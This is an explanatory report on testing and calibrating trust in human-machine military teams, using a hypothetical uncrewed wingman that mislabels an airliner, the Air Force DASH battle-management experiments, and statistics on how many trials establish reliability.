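In July 2026, Nicola Webb and Edmund Hunt of the University of Bristol proposed that teams should aim for enough trust to do the task at hand, instead of waiting to repair trust after a failure. They call this "trust satisficing" (to satisfice is to settle for something good enough). Their proposal focuses on search and rescue and divides the work into three phases.

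Before a mission, leaders carry out the trust survey described earlier, explain how the robots make decisions, and agree on when people should take more control. A slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone, but an unreliable drone flying near civilians would need closer human control.

During the mission, software estimates trust without interrupting people to ask. It might track how often they override a robot, how closely they watch it and how near they stand to it. Each robot keeps one estimate of how much others trust it and another of how much it should trust them. If trust is too low for a task, the robot can try to raise it, or a person can take more control so that the task requires less trust. If a robot is poorly suited to a task, the team can lower trust in it by warning people about its limits.

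After the mission, the team compares the trust estimates with what people did. It also simulates other responses to see whether they would have worked better.

Webb and Hunt report no test of the whole framework. With colleagues, they tried one possible measure on 22 people, each working with two robots in a space of about 200 square metres. Changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. But the researchers had deliberately interrupted communications, which could have disrupted both trust and movement. The measure also has no obvious use for a pilot whose wingman is hundreds of miles away.

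The proposal's main weakness is that people may trust the machine enough to finish a task but still trust it more than they should. A robot that treats every override as a sign of low trust might try to reassure people who were right to override it. Warnings about the robot's limits help only if a person or the robot itself detects those limits in time. For an armed wingman, the proposal's most useful part is probably giving people more control, because that can limit the damage without anyone having to measure trust.

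### A wingman mistakes an airliner for a bomber

Suppose a pilot is on patrol with the uncrewed wingman from the earlier example. The wingman labels a contact as a hostile bomber, but the contact's transponder reply and course show that it is an airliner. The pilot rejects the label but doesn't know what caused the mistake.

How much the pilot should now doubt the wingman depends on how likely a fault was to begin with. In this invented example, a healthy wingman gets 1% of labels wrong and a faulty one gets 20% wrong. Before take-off, the pilot thought there was a 10% chance of a fault.

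| Evidence so far | Chance of a fault | Chance that the next label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 10% | 97% |
| After the mistake | 69% | 86% |
| After five more labels, all correct | 43% | 91% |
| After ten more labels, all correct | 21% | 95% |

If the pilot needs to be 95% sure before accepting a label, one mistake makes the wingman's labels unacceptable, and it takes ten correct labels in a row to make up for it. Those ten have to be about as difficult as the one it got wrong, because ten easy identifications of friendly fighters would be much weaker evidence. An apology would not change any number in the table.

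The pilot doesn't have to send the wingman home, because it can still do other jobs:

| Function | Rest of this sortie | Next sortie, if the cause is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Flying and avoiding collisions | Continue | Continue if the sensors pass a check |
| Searching and tracking | Continue, comparing tracks with the fighter's radar | Continue if the sensors pass a check |
| Identifying contacts | Show the evidence without a label | Same limit |
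| Choosing a target | Stop | Same limit |
| Releasing a weapon | Only at a target identified from another source, with the pilot's approval | Same limit |

These limits give the pilot more work, which matters little on a quiet patrol but might leave the pilot too busy to identify everything during a raid. The commander should therefore decide before take-off whether the wingman may keep labelling fast, incoming missiles after it has misidentified an aircraft.

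How the squadron uses the wingman on later sorties depends on the cause of the failure. If a camera was damaged, technicians can replace it, test that aircraft and lift the limits. If the software was at fault, every wingman with the same version must stay limited until engineers have fixed and tested the software. If the wingman was using an old flight schedule, the squadron has to correct the data and find out which other aircraft received the old schedule.

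The pilot should be able to take authority away from the wingman immediately but should not be able to restore it alone. IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, says a system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence to allow its use in specified contexts. By that standard, someone with test results should decide when and under what conditions the wingman may identify aircraft again. The squadron should tell its other crews about the mistake before they next fly, because rumours can distort trust, as they did with Auto-GCAS.

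## Testing the crew and machine together before deployment

A machine that identifies aircraft well on its own may do badly with a pilot, and a pilot who trusts it may accept its mistakes. Testers therefore have to watch the crew and machine work together before they go into service. For example, a machine might correctly label 90 of 100 contacts as hostile or friendly, while the crew alone would get 80 right, including 8 of the 10 that the machine gets wrong. They would disagree about 26 contacts. The crew would finish with 98 right answers if it settled every disagreement correctly, but only 72 if it settled them all wrongly. The separate scores don't show where in that range the crew will land.

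*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes medical software that detected diabetic eye disease as accurately as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered why only by going there. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) points out that testers have concentrated on how well the technology performs, not on how it fits in with its operators.

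Asking crews whether they trust the machine doesn't fill this gap, because their answers can be a poor guide to how much they rely on it, as they were for the Army aviators.

### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

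People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.23). The second comparison varied with the task and with who was better at it:

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
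| AI better than people | −0.54 |

In one set of experiments, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time on their own, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

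Identifying aircraft is a choice between set options, so these results give reason to doubt that adding a pilot to a good classifier will necessarily improve it. However, the person almost always made the final decision in the tasks studied, so the results are weak evidence about supervising a machine that acts by itself. Picking the better performer after seeing the scores also favours it slightly, because some of its lead may be luck.

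Military testers need to compare the crew-machine team with both the crew alone and the machine alone. If the rules require a person to approve each shot, the comparison with the crew alone shows whether the machine is worth having. The comparison with the machine alone shows how much performance the team loses when the crew rejects good advice.

Most researchers still don't test the machine alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI by itself. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35). Results were better where people and AI did different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments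 had fixed the division in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues call the new finding exploratory, and they made only small checks of the agents' work.

### What the DASH experiments measured

The US Air Force has run its own comparisons in a series called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams spend up to two weeks building tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Each experiment covers one kind of decision.

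| Experiment | Decision | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Which actions are possible and allowed | Seven times faster with tools | Three times as many valid solutions; error rates similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use on a target | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | Accuracy similar to people's |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Whole courses of action | Up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

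The speed gains are large enough to be real, but their size is uncertain. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the battle managers in DASH 1 worked without the tools first and then faced a similar scenario with them. Some of the improvement could be due to practice. Having half of the crews start with the tools would have controlled for this.

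Accounts of DASH 2 differ on the software's speed and accuracy. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference in plans per second, while DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) cites an Air Force colonel who said recommendations came 16 times faster. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's, but adds that one tool's recommendations were valid only about 70% of the time. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that not all the plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather, and a hurried operator could easily miss them.

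DefenseScoop also reports that developers often sat beside the battle managers and improved the tools between runs. That is a good way to build software, but results from crews who helped shape a tool may not hold for a crew that receives the finished version.

The 97% and 48% from DASH 3 compare the best tool with people working by hand. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The problems were deliberately outside the operators' normal training, and everyone used unclassified stand-ins for real data. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the briefing material so its software could read it. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for use.

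Choosing the best of several tools by their test scores also overstates how good the winner is. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, with an 85% chance of getting each plan right, the top score would average about 93% through luck alone. A fair test would score the winner again on new problems.

The published results leave out how good the operators' final choices were and how many invalid plans they caught. Two of the DASH 2 tools reached a pace of 6,000 solutions an hour. At that pace, even a 3% error rate would give the crew 180 bad solutions an hour. The evidence on trust is anecdotal. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes a lieutenant who was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools after seeing that some of their outputs were "about 80% solutions".

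In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools: one identified a problem, another matched weapons or other resources to it, and a third wrote the plans. If each were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 91% of the time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes a captain as saying the team completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one, but the Air Force was still analysing the data. In the latest DASH, researchers compared runs with and without the tools and studied the demands on operators. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, gives no performance figures.

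### A joint test plan

For the uncrewed wingman from the earlier example, a test of aircraft identification might look like this:

| Part of the test | What testers do |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Give similar contacts to the pilot alone, the wingman alone and both together, and vary the order |
| Pilots | Use squadron pilots with normal training who did not help develop the wingman |
| Hidden errors | Plant wrong labels of several kinds, and fly some sorties with none |
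| Degraded equipment | Ice the camera, delay the data link or block transponder replies without warning |
| Unscripted events | Let an opposing team change its tactics and reroute a civilian flight |
| Records | Log what the pilot saw, opened, said and decided, with times, as well as the outcome |

The wingman's solo runs should use recorded data or disabled weapons so testers can assess its decisions without giving it authority to fire.

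Test pilots and developers are poor substitutes for squadron pilots because they know where the software is weak. Unscripted testing matters because the Patriot missile system repeatedly had friendly-fire incidents in tests when events departed from the script.

Testers need to record each decision because a bad one can turn out well by luck. A pilot who approves a shot at an airliner has failed even if the simulated missile misses. The log should separate the wrong labels the pilot accepted from the right labels the pilot rejected, as in the earlier example of 200 identifications. It should also show whether the pilot had enough time and evidence to catch each error, so that testers know whether to change the training, the display or the deadline.

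The testers should write down what counts as passing before the first flight, because a team that has spent years on the wingman may otherwise explain away its failures. They might require the pair to approve fewer wrongful shots than the pilot alone, reject no more than 10% of correct labels, and accept at most two of 60 planted wrong ones. Meeting that last limit would show with 95% confidence that the pair's true rate of accepting wrong labels is below about 10%. The testers should also agree on what would end the test immediately, such as a weapon release that nobody approved. If engineers change the software partway through, the testers should start the count again.

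### How many clean trials are enough

A test without any failures can look more reassuring than it is. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be about one in 10. Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. If one of those 3,000 trials fails, the rate could be as high as about one in 630, and testers would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no other failures, to show that it is below one in 1,000.

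Testers can reduce the number of trials they need by planting errors. A friendly aircraft becomes an approved target only if the wingman labels it hostile and the pilot accepts the label. If the wingman mislabels fewer than one friendly aircraft in 100 and pilots accept fewer than one wrong label in 10, fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 will become an approved target. To be 95% sure of both limits at once, testers need about 370 friendly aircraft that the wingman labels correctly and 36 planted wrong labels that no pilot accepts, or about 400 trials instead of 3,000. This method fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, or if pilots check more carefully because they know they are in a test.

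The trials also have to be independent. Ten pilots who see 300 contacts each do not provide 3,000 independent trials, because a pilot who misreads the display once may well misread it again. If the correlation between results from the same pilot is even 0.01, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to only about 750 independent ones, and a record with no failures shows a failure rate below one in 250.

No practical number of trials is enough to demonstrate that a system is safe from very rare disasters. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. That could take existing test fleets decades or even centuries. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion among safety researchers, objects that developers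 don't start from total ignorance, since they take many precautions before a car reaches the road. It is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. The simple calculation is still useful for exposing claims that rest on far too little evidence.

### What simulation can and cannot add

In a simulator, testers can repeat the same engagement with the pilot alone, the autonomous wingman alone and both together, and can include mistakes that would kill people in the air. They can also test the wingman alone on far more contacts than it could meet in flight. But a million simulated contacts tighten the limit on the failure rate only for the simulated world. If the simulator's designers left out sun glare on a wet runway, testers won't discover that the glare interferes with the camera, however many runs they do.

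The National Academies committee warned that testbeds without real-world uncertainty would miss something essential. DASH 3 had this limitation. Its simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced airfield closures and delays manually.

Flying some of the same scenarios live provides only a rough check on the simulator. If pilots accepted two of 40 planted errors in the simulator and six of 40 in flight, the difference could easily be chance. Live flights are more useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to simulate. Testers can then add these to the simulator and study them in large numbers.

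### When an update voids the results

Evidence that a system is reliable applies to the version that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises that every new version of a self-driving car's software needs some road testing, although strong earlier evidence can reduce the amount. The National Academies committee wanted tests with users before every update, especially one that changes what the display shows or how the system behaves.

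Testers don't have to repeat every test for a new version. They could replay 10,000 recorded contacts through the old and new versions, and if 50 labels change, examine those 50 and show them to crews. Replaying contacts is not enough when the display changes, because pilots might miss a warning that has moved even if every label stays the same.

Testing every update with crews takes too long if updates are frequent. If a test takes 400 trials and crews can complete 40 a day, an update every two weeks would keep the wingman in testing for ten days out of 14. It would be better to group the changes that affect crews into a few releases a year. Urgent repairs could still be allowed in between, with limits on what the wingman may do until crews have tested them.

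Test results can also go out of date even when the software stays the same. A target classifier that learned from images of one region may do worse in another, a problem called concept drift. In 2022 the committee found that the Pentagon had no system for regularly checking for this problem.

### Gaps that remain since 2022

The National Academies report listed what researchers and the armed forces still needed to test crews and machines together properly. The US military and researchers have made uneven progress since.

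| Needed in 2022 | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Laboratories where researchers can swap software in and out | Largely met for battle management, where an Air Force interface connects competing tools |
| Ways to measure how AI biases people's decisions | Partly met by experiments with wrong advice, such as the one at West Point |
| Agreed measures of trust | Still missing; Army researchers wrote yet another survey in 2025 |
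| Tests for situations beyond what the AI can handle | Piecemeal; DASH deliberately used unfamiliar problems, but has published no results on how crews recover from failures |
| A record of errors and odd behaviour for every AI system | The Senate committee's draft bill of June 2026 would create one for autonomous weapons |

Federal News Network reports that another National Academies study, on how the Air Force tests AI, called for sweeping changes, including much more work on how people and machines interact in military settings. Singh and Szajnfarber's 2025 criticism suggests that the main problem, testing the technology without its operators, remained three years after the first report.

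### Who should sign off

The manufacturer and the office buying the wingman should supply evidence but not approve the wingman themselves, because both lose time and money if it fails. An independent test director should certify the test results. The commander who will send the crew on missions should then decide whether to accept the remaining risk, since that commander knows the mission and will answer for the outcome. If the wingman also needs the senior review in Directive 3000.09, the reviewers should see the same evidence.

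The evidence from the test should include the result for each criterion with its margin of error, every wrong label that a pilot accepted, any untested conditions, and the known faults. Crews also need the list of faults, which Patriot's operators did not have in 2003. Pilots who took part in the test should be able to attach a written objection that the commander must read.

The approval should specify the software version, the permitted functions and conditions, and the training a crew must have. For example, a commander might let the wingman search and track in any weather but propose identities only when its camera has a clear view. In a war, a commander may reasonably field a wingman before the tests are complete if waiting would lead to more deaths. The approval should then list the missing tests, limit the wingman to functions where mistakes can be reversed, and expire on a fixed date.
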